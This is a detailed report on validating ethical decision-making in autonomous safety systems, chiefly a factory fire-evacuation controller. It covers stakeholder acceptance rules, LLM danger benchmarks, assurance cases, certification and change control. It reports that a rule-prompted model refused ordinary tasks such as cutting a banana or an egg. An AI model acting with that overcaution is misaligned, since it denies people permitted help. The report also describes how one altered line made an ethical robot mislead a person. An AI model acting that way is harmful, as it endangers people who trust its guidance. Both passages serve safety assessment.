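### How many people have to accept a decision?

The three profiles agree when the risk is low or very high and disagree when it is between 60% and 80%. The table shows which action each profile expects and which actions would pass under each of four acceptance rules, leaving aside the scores for principles. "Accept" means accepting the patient's refusal. A profile "strongly objects" if the action is two steps from the one it expects, for example trying now when it expects the robot to accept the refusal.

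| | Below 50% | 50–60% | 60–70% | 70–80% | Above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate expects | Accept | Later | Later | Later | Now |
| Clinician expects | Accept | Later | Now | Now | Now |
| Ethics board expects | Accept | Later | Later | Now | Now |
| **Passes if one accepts** | Accept | Later | Later or now | Later or now | Now |
| **Passes if all accept** | Accept | Later | Nothing | Nothing | Now |
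| **Passes if none strongly objects** | Accept or later | Any action | Later or now | Later or now | Later or now |
| **Passes if two accept and none strongly objects** | Accept | Later | Later | Now | Now |

If a decision needs acceptance from only one profile, the robot may press a patient at 62% risk immediately and leave a patient at 78% until later. At least one profile accepts each decision, but no single profile would treat the patient at greater risk less urgently. The rule also becomes more lenient as the designers consult more people. For example, if each profile accepts one of three actions, independently and with equal probability, an action picked at random has a 70% chance of being accepted by at least one of three profiles, and a 98% chance with ten profiles.

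Dyoub and Lisi adopted the rule to avoid treating principled disagreement as a malfunction, and it does that. It is also useful for finding errors, because a decision that nobody accepts is almost certainly wrong. But a decision that one person in ten accepts may be wrong too, so the rule provides little evidence that people will accept the system.

Requiring everyone to accept an action goes to the other extreme, because no action passes between 60% and 80%. In a hospital this can be the right result. The robot calls a nurse, which fits the Andersons' view that machines should leave disputed decisions to people. An evacuation controller has no time to hand over the decision, and if it falls back on the plain alarm, somebody may reject that too.

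Letting an action pass whenever nobody strongly objects is too weak a rule by itself. At a risk of 55%, all three profiles expect the robot to try again later, yet every action passes. Combining it with a majority rule works better and leaves exactly one action at each level of risk in this example. People could still misuse the power to object by calling everything unacceptable, so each objection should come with a reason that others can examine, such as "this raises my risk and I never agreed to it".

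### Can a trained model judge instead?

Consulting people is slow, so a manufacturer may be tempted to let a trained model judge the decisions, or even make them. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure how well such models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which used AI to turn hospital injury reports and photographs of homes and offices into short scenes. Each scene came with an instruction, such as leaving a wet floor without a warning sign, and the model being tested had to say whether it was undesirable. People decided the correct answers by vote.

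On the injury scenes, the answers of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo each matched people's about 90% of the time. Adding a list of six rules to the request raised Gemini's figure from 89.7% to 94.7%, while adding Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics lowered it to 87.6%. Rules also produced odd refusals. In a live demonstration, the model would not allow anyone to cut a banana because one rule required it to protect fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues decline to call this an error because people disagree about it too.

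*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) made the tests harder with 319 written scenes, 287 videos and 164 images. The three best models at the time correctly named the type of danger in a written scene 92% of the time on average. They did much worse at predicting what an action would do, which is the skill an evacuation controller needs most. The top score was 74% for predicting whether an action would remove, reduce or increase the danger, and 66% for predicting how serious an injury could still be afterwards. When the images came with limits on what the robot could handle, such as a maximum weight, even the best model broke them in 38.6% of cases.

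Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones do better. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's July 2026 robot model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. The latest test in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, also checks whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain, according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). However, the terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibit safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. *ARC* (2026) adds that a good result in ASIMOV-Agentic does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

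For ethical validation, the main limitation is how the researchers chose the questions. Jindal and colleagues had five people label each written scene and removed scenes on which the labels differed too much. This makes sense for a test of common knowledge about danger. But a high score then shows agreement with people only where people agree with one another, because the filter removes questions like the disputed choices between exits.

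### Rewording the question

A model's moral judgement is of little use if it depends on how somebody phrases the question. Tests from 2026 suggest that simple rewording now has little effect:

- *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put reworded clinical cases to three leading models. They departed from their usual decision less than 9% of the time on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% found when repeating the same wording.
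- *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs.
- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 pairs, for example about whether to move a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first, and found no reliable change in any of four models.

Changing the narrative voice or the format of the request alters language models' moral verdicts more than small edits do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as changed when the same question was asked again. Retelling the story in a neutral first-person or third-person voice changed 24.3%. The format of the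 request had the largest effect. Verdicts matched in only 35.7% of cases across three formats: explaining before the verdict, explaining after it, and answering in free text without set categories. Part of that disagreement comes from the method, because another model sorted the free-text answers into five categories, a task on which two people agreed only 66% of the time.

A consistent model is not necessarily a good judge. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that the model itself had rated. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%. But in 44.0% of conflicts it still sided with whichever party told the story, compared with 45.3% before training.

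Consistency can even be a fault when a system gives similar ratings to morally different scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), researchers changed a few words of a moral scenario so that its meaning changed. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and −0.32 to someone who pays them off before buying food for their children. The small model GPT-4o-mini rated the two at 3.70 and 3.81, so the change in meaning barely affected its ratings.

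The published plant controller contains no language model, but a tester can run the same two checks on it. Renaming the exits, listing them in another order or swapping a manager's position with a cleaner's should not change the routes it recommends. Locking a door or replacing a worker with one who uses a wheelchair should change them whenever the change affects who can escape. The manager and cleaner swap is especially important if a maker adds a language model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on ten scenarios, varying only a person's demographic details in each. The model's verdict varied in three scenarios when it answered immediately and in one when it reasoned first.

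### Should a machine make these decisions at all?

Some critics object to letting machines make ethical decisions at all, so they would not proceed to these tests. The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that none of the usual reasons for building moral machines is convincing. In their view, preventing harm is mostly a matter of ordinary safety, which doesn't require moral reasoning, and companies should not sell supposedly moral robots until someone gives better reasons for building them. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey argues that robots lack the biological basis for moral understanding, so people should keep them out of situations that require it.

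Defenders of the evacuation controller can reply that using a fixed alarm is also a moral choice. In the simulations, both the plain alarm and the rule "stop immediately" led to more deaths than the best alternative. A company that keeps such a rule after seeing a better one has accepted the extra deaths, even if no computer compared the options.

This reply shows that rejecting the controller is not neutral, but not that a machine should make the choice. People chose the fixed alarm in advance, and anyone can find out what it will do. The same people could choose a better fixed rule, such as the rule that a burning train continues to the end of the tunnel.

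Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right about most of the functions proposed for the plant, such as halting a dangerous machine, alerting staff to a motionless worker, or giving exit advice that lowers everybody's risk. These are ordinary safety functions, and calling them ethical adds nothing. The argument fails when protecting one worker endangers another, because each option is then safe for somebody, and calling an option safe does not settle which to choose.

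Sharkey's objection is strongest in those cases, especially against a component that has learned its own weights for people's interests. It is weaker against a component that applies a rule people debated, wrote down and accepted, because those people made the moral decision and the machine only predicts which exit satisfies the rule.

How people can check a decision also depends on how much time they have. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest that a machine could present an operator with the arguments for and against each option. This would work for deciding which wounded worker the firefighters should reach first, because their commander is on site and can make the choice. But nobody can weigh arguments about exits in the first ten seconds of a fire, so the workforce has to settle those trade-offs beforehand.

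### Validating the plant controller

A validation exercise for the plant needs scenarios, people and a rule fixed in advance. Most scenarios should come at random from the realistic mix of fires used in earlier tests. If 59 such decisions all pass, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the same people would reject fewer than 5% of the controller's decisions. A random sample may contain few hard cases, so the tester adds about a dozen deliberately, for example:

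| Scenario | What people have to judge |
|---|---|
| Two colleagues at one machine get different exits | Whether splitting up a team is acceptable if it saves time |
| The rescue of one slow worker takes as long as that of two fast ones | Whether speed may decide who gets help |
| A staircase has room for 30 of the 37 workers | Whether the nearest go first or a lottery decides |
| The west door is best under 45 of 81 sets of assumptions | Whether uncertain advice is better than a plain alarm |
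| The controller knows that its advice raises one worker's risk | Whether the legal limit on such advice matches people's own view |

At three minutes each, 71 scenarios take about three and a half hours, which is manageable over two or three sessions.

All 37 workers can take part, divided into groups by where they work. Workers who need step-free routes, regular contractors and the local fire brigade each form a separate group. Before the vote, a lawyer and an ethicist check the scenarios and remove unlawful options, since a majority vote cannot make them lawful. Neither they nor the employer can vote, but the employer can always decline to install the system.

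Participants see each option's risk for every group, without being told which option the controller chose. Half of them see expected deaths and half see expected survivors, because wording influences people as well as models. They rate every option as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and give a reason whenever they rate one unacceptable.

The controller's decision passes if most people in at least half of the groups find it acceptable, and no more than a third of any group find it unacceptable. The second condition protects small groups. In the earlier example of 30 workers at one end of the plant and seven at the other, plan A lowers the risk of death for the 30 from 10% to 2% and leaves the seven at 40%. Suppose they vote as follows:

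| Group | Acceptable | Tolerable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 workers | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| The seven workers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All 37 together | 28 | 5 | 4 |

In a single vote of the whole workforce, 11% reject the plan, so it passes. When votes are counted by group, four of the seven (57%) reject it, so it fails, even though it is lawful and makes nobody worse off than the plain alarm would. They might object because the people in most danger gain nothing.

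The designers could then propose plan C, which lowers everyone's risk by five percentage points but results in 0.55 more expected deaths than plan A. If the 30 reject plan C, no controller setting will satisfy both groups. The employer can ask both groups to agree on a default, or build another exit near the seven. Either way, the tester needs new scenarios for the next round.

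## Building the case, having it assessed and keeping it valid

Before a system can be approved, somebody has to explain how the proofs, test results and workers' votes fit together. An assurance case does this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety. Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Railway standards also require them, so the maker of the autonomous train will have to write one. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires technical documentation and a risk assessment but no assurance case. The maker of a plant controller should still write one, because the assessor will otherwise have to guess how the evidence fits together.

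Many cases use the Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format developed at the University of York in the 1990s. The writer puts the main claim at the top, splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and notes the context and assumptions beside them. The result is weaker than a proof because new facts can invalidate it. For example, an inspection in March may support the claim that the west corridor is clear, but the claim becomes false if somebody stacks pallets there in April.

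*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the main criticisms of the method: engineers get little guidance on building a good argument, tend to look for evidence that confirms it, and struggle to express uncertainty. In a well-known failure, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. One remedy is for the assessor to start from the claim that the system is dangerous and look for evidence of that.

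### Methods for learned components and autonomous systems

Researchers at York have written two of the most detailed methods. The first, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), covers components that learn from data. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends with a piece of the argument.

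AMLAS helps most with turning a system requirement into one that a tester can apply to a model. In one example, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that each box it draws around a person in the image be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person. For the plant, "recognise a second fire" might become "report both fires within three readings in 99% of the recordings that contain two".

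The team must also predict the model's mistakes, log them and design the rest of the system to stay safe despite them. For instance, the system can take a majority vote over several camera images. If the model is right about each image 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a vote over five images is right about 94% of the time. But the vote would not help if smoke on the lens spoiled all five images.

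AMLAS covers only the learned component and focuses on models that people train beforehand on labelled examples. It would suit a trained classifier in the plant, but not the digital twin or a network that keeps learning. Engineers have applied it to complete examples. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a case for a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the method requires. That system was a demonstrator in a simulator. Hawkins and Picardi wrote a case for a satellite component that raises wildfire alerts, and describe it as the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component. (The braking case has some claim to that title too.)

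The second method covers the whole autonomous system. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which they updated in July 2026. Its eight stages run from defining where the system will operate to verifying it there. SACE adds a separate claim that the system stays safe outside the conditions its designers planned for. The plant controller needs this claim because strategy 3 is for situations that the classifier cannot place.

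SACE also compares the real state of the world with what the system believes. For one exit, there are four combinations:

| | Controller believes the exit is clear | Controller believes the exit is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The exit is clear | Correct belief | Workers take a longer route, and other exits become crowded |
| The exit is blocked | Workers walk into danger | Correct belief |

Three exits give 64 combinations, and the beliefs are wrong in 56 of them. The number of combinations grew in the same way when a team from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, AtkinsRéalis and York tried SACE on a robotic glovebox, a sealed box for handling nuclear material. The team ranked the outcomes by severity to find those that could hurt someone (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024, *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*). They found no guidance in SACE on how to show that they had considered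 every relevant condition, so they relied on peer review.

The glovebox hardware was real but the AI that would run it was hypothetical, and the team had completed only the first two stages when it wrote the paper. The team supplied the work to a scheme in which Britain's nuclear regulator explores new technology, not as part of a licence application. *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* reports that its team chose SACE for the vehicle but struggled to find evidence of anyone using the method in practice. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE to trains that exist only as concepts.

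SACE covers a system only up to deployment and leaves ethics to separate guidance. It takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so a maker could follow all eight stages correctly even if its system used an unfair rule for choosing exits.

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing up the work before anyone writes the argument, by separating an autonomous system into three layers. In the plant, the reactions layer runs the door motors and alarms, the rules layer applies the written rules, and the principles layer handles situations that the rules don't cover or that need an exception. An assessor can then use a different method for each layer, such as ordinary testing for the motors and model checking for the rules.

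They suggest finding requirements by looking at how society licenses the people who do the job now. A train driver's examiners check knowledge of the rules but take for granted that the driver will not halt in a tunnel without a good reason. For software, somebody has to write that expectation down and test it in scenarios, since a program could pass a written exam using stored answers. The approach suits the train better than the plant, where nobody is licensed to decide which workers should take the more dangerous exit.

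Fisher and colleagues also warn that a system can meet a safety requirement by doing nothing. An air traffic controller could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft, and an evacuation controller could avoid giving bad advice by never advising anyone. The requirements therefore need to include a minimum level of service. They present case studies of the framework from seven fields but no certified product.

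### Arguing that the use is ethically acceptable

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend the assurance case to ethics in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. Their top-level claim is that using the system for its intended purpose and in its intended setting is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably object. Because an objection must be reasonable, a worker who votes against the controller out of dislike for the employer does not defeat the claim. Nor does workers' silence support the claim if they are silent because they fear the employer.

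The team first fills in three tables, which list each group's benefits, remaining risks and loss of control over its own affairs. It then checks whether the distribution is fair. Three findings count against deployment:

- A group bears risk and gets no benefit.
- A group bears risk, gets only a minimal benefit and receives no compensation.
- The system unduly restricts the freedom of people directly at risk.

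Porter and colleagues hold that nobody should deploy the system as described if its designers cannot remove such a problem. Otherwise, the team checks that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. It then discusses the tables with the people affected, or representatives they trust, and adjusts the design until everyone can endorse the result. An independent person, such as an ethicist, keeps powerful parties from dominating the discussion.

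The earlier example of 30 workers at one end of a plant and seven at the other shows how strict this is. Plan D fails because it raises the seven workers' risk of death from 40% to 43%. Plan A also fails. It leaves their risk at 40%, but the controller tracks their position all year, so they give up some privacy and get nothing in return. The employer would have to improve their chances of survival, for example with another exit, because money is a poor substitute when someone's life is at stake.

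Porter and colleagues illustrated their argument with an imaginary robot taxi. Its first trial on a real system was on Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients of Britain's National Health Service after cataract surgery and for other routine checks. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) worked through the argument in four workshops. They found good support for benefits to patients and hospitals, but much less for benefits to clinicians. Hospitals decide to use Dora, and individual clinicians generally cannot refuse. Clinicians also have little power to intervene once Dora starts calling patients, perhaps 80 at a time, yet they may be blamed if something goes wrong.

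Safety tests would probably have missed this, so the method was useful. A plant supervisor with only a few seconds to cancel bad advice could end up in the same position. But the trial does not establish that Dora is acceptable, because the results were interim and only the paper's own team took part, half of it from the company that makes Dora. Porter and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no settled way to measure non-financial benefits or lost autonomy.

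A single case can combine these methods. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a safety argument that covers the whole system. This suits the plant because a safe classifier is of little use as part of an unfair evacuation plan.

### A case for the plant controller

The top claim for the plant might read: "In a fire in hall 2, with up to 37 workers present, version 3.2 of the controller saves more people than a plain alarm would, and knowingly sends nobody on a more dangerous route." It names the version, place and number of people because the evidence applies only to them. Five smaller claims support it:

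| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are lawful and the people affected accept them | Legal review, votes by group, tables of benefits and risks | Workers may not have felt free to object |
| The controller follows the rules | Proofs, with a list of assumptions | The installed program may differ from the verified one |
| Its sensors and predictions are good enough | Sensor error rates, drills, tests against an independent fire model | Nobody can test the casualty figures directly |
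| Advice arrives in time, and the plain alarm takes over if the controller fails | Timing tests on a busy computer, deliberate faults, drills | A real fire may damage several parts at once |
| Changes do not undermine the other claims | Version checks, monitoring, a plan for updates | Small changes may add up |

An assessor can test the structure by trying to imagine a fire in which all five smaller claims are true but the top claim is false. Without the fourth claim, this would be easy, because the controller could choose the right exit but announce it through a loudspeaker that nobody can hear above the presses.

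The third claim is the weakest. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in each of the first two claims, 90% in the third, 98% in the fourth and 97% in the fifth. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five claims are true is about 84%. Depending on how the doubts overlap, it could be as low as 83% or as high as 90%. More proofs about the rules could raise the 84% by only about one percentage point, while raising confidence in the third claim, about the predictions, to 95% would add nearly five. These confidence levels are invented, and real assessors rarely have a sound basis for such precise ones, but the exercise still helps a maker decide where to spend its testing budget.

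### What assessors have approved so far

The nearest railway precedent is safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train that ended in March 2025. Its partners wanted a sound safety case for a train that runs on ordinary open track, where people and animals can get in the way. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) illustrates part of the argument with a model that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track. Engineers list the known weaknesses of such models, turn each one into requirements they can check, and attach evidence that the model meets them.

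Nobody certified the driverless train in the safe.trAIn project. According to DIN's *safe.trAIn*, the partners developed the system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. Fraunhofer's *safe.trAIn* reports that the project's inspection organisations, known as TÜVs, prepared a conceptual assessment. Such an assessment is an expert opinion on a planned argument and does not have the legal effect of an authorisation. A later German project, AutomatedTrain, has demonstrated driverless operation with a real Siemens Mireo train, which Global Railway Review describes as groundwork for future approval. Both projects cover driving and obstacle detection, but not the decision about where a burning train should stop.

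Regulators in other fields have approved products that contain trained models. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes without a doctor interpreting them. In 2021 Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which could drive in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h with a driver ready to take over. Both approvals are narrow. Neither covers a method of weighing one person's life against another's, and no component that does this appears to hold a safety certificate.

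A buyer should therefore check in the certificate which version, function and conditions it covers. Dora, for example, carries the British UKCA mark, which is unrelated to the ethics workshops. It has the mark as a medical device in Class 1, the lowest risk class, for which the maker usually declares conformity itself.

Ethics labels can also mislead buyers. IEEE CertifAIEd is a voluntary programme in which trained assessors examine a system for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and systems that pass receive a mark. The assessment can reveal, for example, that nobody is responsible for a threshold. But it does not set a failure rate for evacuation advice or replace the conformity assessment that the law requires. If a controller needs a declaration of conformity and comes with an ethics mark instead, the plant's owner should turn it down. The owner also cannot assume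 from a CE mark that anyone examined how the controller chooses between workers.

### What the decision log must hold

After a fire, investigators need to find out whether the sensors, the predictions, the rules or the messages failed. The log should let them replay the decision without the maker's help:

| Record | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|
| Versions of the program, rules, map and digital twin | Whether the approved system was running |
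| Sensor readings, with times and gaps | What the controller could have known |
| The classifier's answer and the strategy used | Whether it recognised the situation |
| Options removed, and the rule that removed each | Whether the law and the written rules limited the choice |
| Predictions for each worker and option, with random seeds and unfinished runs | Whether the choice was clear, close or lucky |
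| Messages, door commands and confirmations | Whether the advice reached people |
| Cancelled advice and use of the fallback | What the supervisor and the plain alarm did |

The log should include the predictions, since they take up little space. Simulating four options 50 times each for 37 workers gives 7,400 outcomes per decision. If each outcome takes one byte, a controller that makes a new decision every ten seconds for 20 minutes produces less than a megabyte. The harder problem is that a fire may destroy the log, so the controller should send a copy to another building as it writes.

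The Machinery Regulation requires decision records for self-evolving systems to be kept for one year, and logs of the safety software versions uploaded after sale to be kept for five. A plant may have a serious fire only once in decades, so the owner should keep records of fires and drills for longer where data protection law allows, and delete routine position data much sooner.

Fires are too rare to reveal most problems, so the owner has to monitor the assumptions in the case. If the case assumes that the controller has a current position for 98% of workers, the owner can measure that figure every day. A drop to 90% invalidates part of the case even if there has never been a fire. Other warning signs are conflicting sensor readings, a rise in unfamiliar inputs, and drills in which people move more slowly than predicted.

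For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as one in a power station, the AI Act sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting a serious incident to the authorities, or ten days if someone has died. A maker of machinery must tell the authorities immediately if it finds that a product presents a risk, and employers have their own duties to report accidents. A maker might argue that there was no incident because the controller ran as designed, even though five people died. To prevent this, the contract should define a reportable event by its result. The definition could include any death or injury after somebody followed the system's advice, any cancelled advice, and any message later found to have directed people towards danger.

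### One changed line

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield showed how little it takes to make an ethical robot harmful. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used two humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall, in a game with two buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. One robot played a person who did not know which button was right. The other knew, and could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either one. About once a second it predicted where both of them would end up after each action, and scored the results:

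score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong button. Somebody standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and somebody two metres away scores almost 1. The ethical robot chose the action that gave the person the best score, so it pointed to the right button whenever the person headed for the wrong one.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that combined the scores. When the line used the robot's own score instead of the person's, the robot went to the right button itself and ignored the person. When a minus sign reversed the person's score, the robot pointed to the wrong button whenever the person was heading for the right one. All three versions used the same prediction software, so better prediction would have made the hostile robot more effective.

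The experiment was small, and the robot playing the person obeyed every gesture. The weakness is also not unique to ethical robots, since reversing a sign in a car's braking software would be dangerous too. But the result matters for the evacuation controller because much of its evidence concerns prediction. With one reversed sign, the controller in the simulated fire would send everyone east, where 25 of the 37 die, and the digital twin would still pass all its validation tests.

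A test that covers the whole decision would expose a reversed sign in the first simulated fire. A smaller change, such as giving contractors' lives a weight of 0.9, is harder to catch because most decisions would stay the same. The tester would have to compare fires in which a contractor and an employee swap places. Change control therefore needs two people to approve any edit to the decision rule, a full set of tests on the finished program, and a digital signature that lets the controller check whether its software is the approved version.

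Vanderelst and Winfield considered a robot that has to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and stops working if it cannot. In a burning plant, the network may fail just when people need the controller. The controller should instead check the software's signature at start-up and after each update, and leave the plain alarm in charge if the check fails. A signature proves only who approved the software, and that person may be the one who changed the line of code. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that technical checks will not stop a determined designer with bad intentions, so the law also has to hold people responsible.

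### From one plant's fire to a rule for the whole fleet

Trentesaux and Karnouskos propose that designers turn a logged situation into a new classifier entry for the whole fleet. Other plants can then benefit from what designers learned from a real fire at one of them. But the log records the result only for the exit the controller chose. If everyone escaped through the west door, the designers do not know whether the north door would have worked as well, or whether the workers were lucky. A response that fails one time in five still has an 80% chance of succeeding in its first fire. The designers therefore have to rerun the case in a detailed fire model, with varied assumptions, before they write a rule. They also need to separate general lessons from local ones, since another plant's west door may lead to a solvent store.

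A mistake in a shared update reaches every plant as quickly as a useful lesson does. Suppose a maker serves 200 plants, each with one fire every ten years, and a bad entry spoils the advice in 5% of fires. One plant would be affected about once in 200 years, but the fleet would have one bad evacuation a year. Trying the update at a few plants first, as software companies often do with customers, would reveal the problem too slowly, because ten trial plants would take about 20 years to produce one affected fire. The maker can learn more by replaying the library of past and simulated fires. It can also run the new version silently beside the old one during drills and false alarms, as AMLAS suggests for testing a new system in its real surroundings.

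An unplanned update that adds risk is a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation only if it also needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

The entry "hot vapour near machine 4" made the classifier mistake small fires for steam leaks, which clearly added risk. The entry was also unplanned if the maker's original risk assessment did not cover such entries. But it probably requires no new protection of that kind, because correcting a classifier does not require a new guard. Read literally, the definition would therefore not cover an update that could send workers into a fire. If the designers also added steam detectors that closed the route through the safety controller, the same update could well be a substantial modification.

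Even when the definition does not apply, if a notified body has certified the type, the maker must tell it about changes that may affect conformity and get additional approval for them. The AI Act's definition, which matters for a power station's controller, is wider. It covers any unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose, whether or not anyone has to add a guard. Changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt.

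A good plan for updates therefore states in advance what may change, which tests each change must pass, and where the permission ends. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), also from the safe.trAIn project, argues that driverless trains need a process in which safety assessment accompanies continuous development. In medicine, the FDA already lets makers agree such a plan with it beforehand. For the plant, the plan might look like this:

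| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Identical replacement for a failed sensor | Test the sensor and record the change |
| New computer or operating system | Repeat the timing and repeatability tests, and check the proofs' assumptions |
| New wall, machine or working pattern | Update the map and validate the affected area again |
| New classifier entry that leads to an already approved response | Replay every past case, and have an independent engineer review each changed decision |
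| New response, kind of emergency or fallback | New assessment of the affected claims before use |
| New way of weighing people's interests | New legal review, new vote and new assessment |

Many permitted changes can still add up to a different controller. The plan should also require a full review after a fixed number of new entries, such as 20, or after two years, whichever comes first.

### When an assessor should refuse

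An assessor learns more by asking for a demonstration than by asking whether a document exists. These questions apply to the plant, and most of them also fit the train:

| Question | Answer that should lead to refusal |
|---|---|
| Which version, place and emergencies does the case cover? | "Any emergency", or a version other than the installed one |
| Who decided how to weigh people's interests, and who accepted it? | "The engineers", or "the model learned it" |
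| Whom does the advice put in more danger than a plain alarm would? | "We only have totals" |
| Who judged whether the test decisions were right? | The controller's own digital twin |
| What have you found that counts against approval? | "Nothing", from a team that did not look |
| What happens if the controller fails after the first message? | No tested fallback, or an alarm that leaves workers with contradictory instructions |
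| Can you replay a decision from the last drill? | The maker cannot reproduce it or explain the difference |
| Who can change the decision rule? | One person, without anyone else noticing |
| What may you change without asking us? | "Improvements" |

A project can continue after a refusal. If the evidence is good for single fires but poor for double ones, the assessor can approve the controller for single fires and require the plain alarm for the rest, provided that the system can reliably tell them apart. The assessor can set a deadline for supplying a missing translation of the manual, but a missing fallback must be added before the controller is used, because a fire may happen before the deadline.
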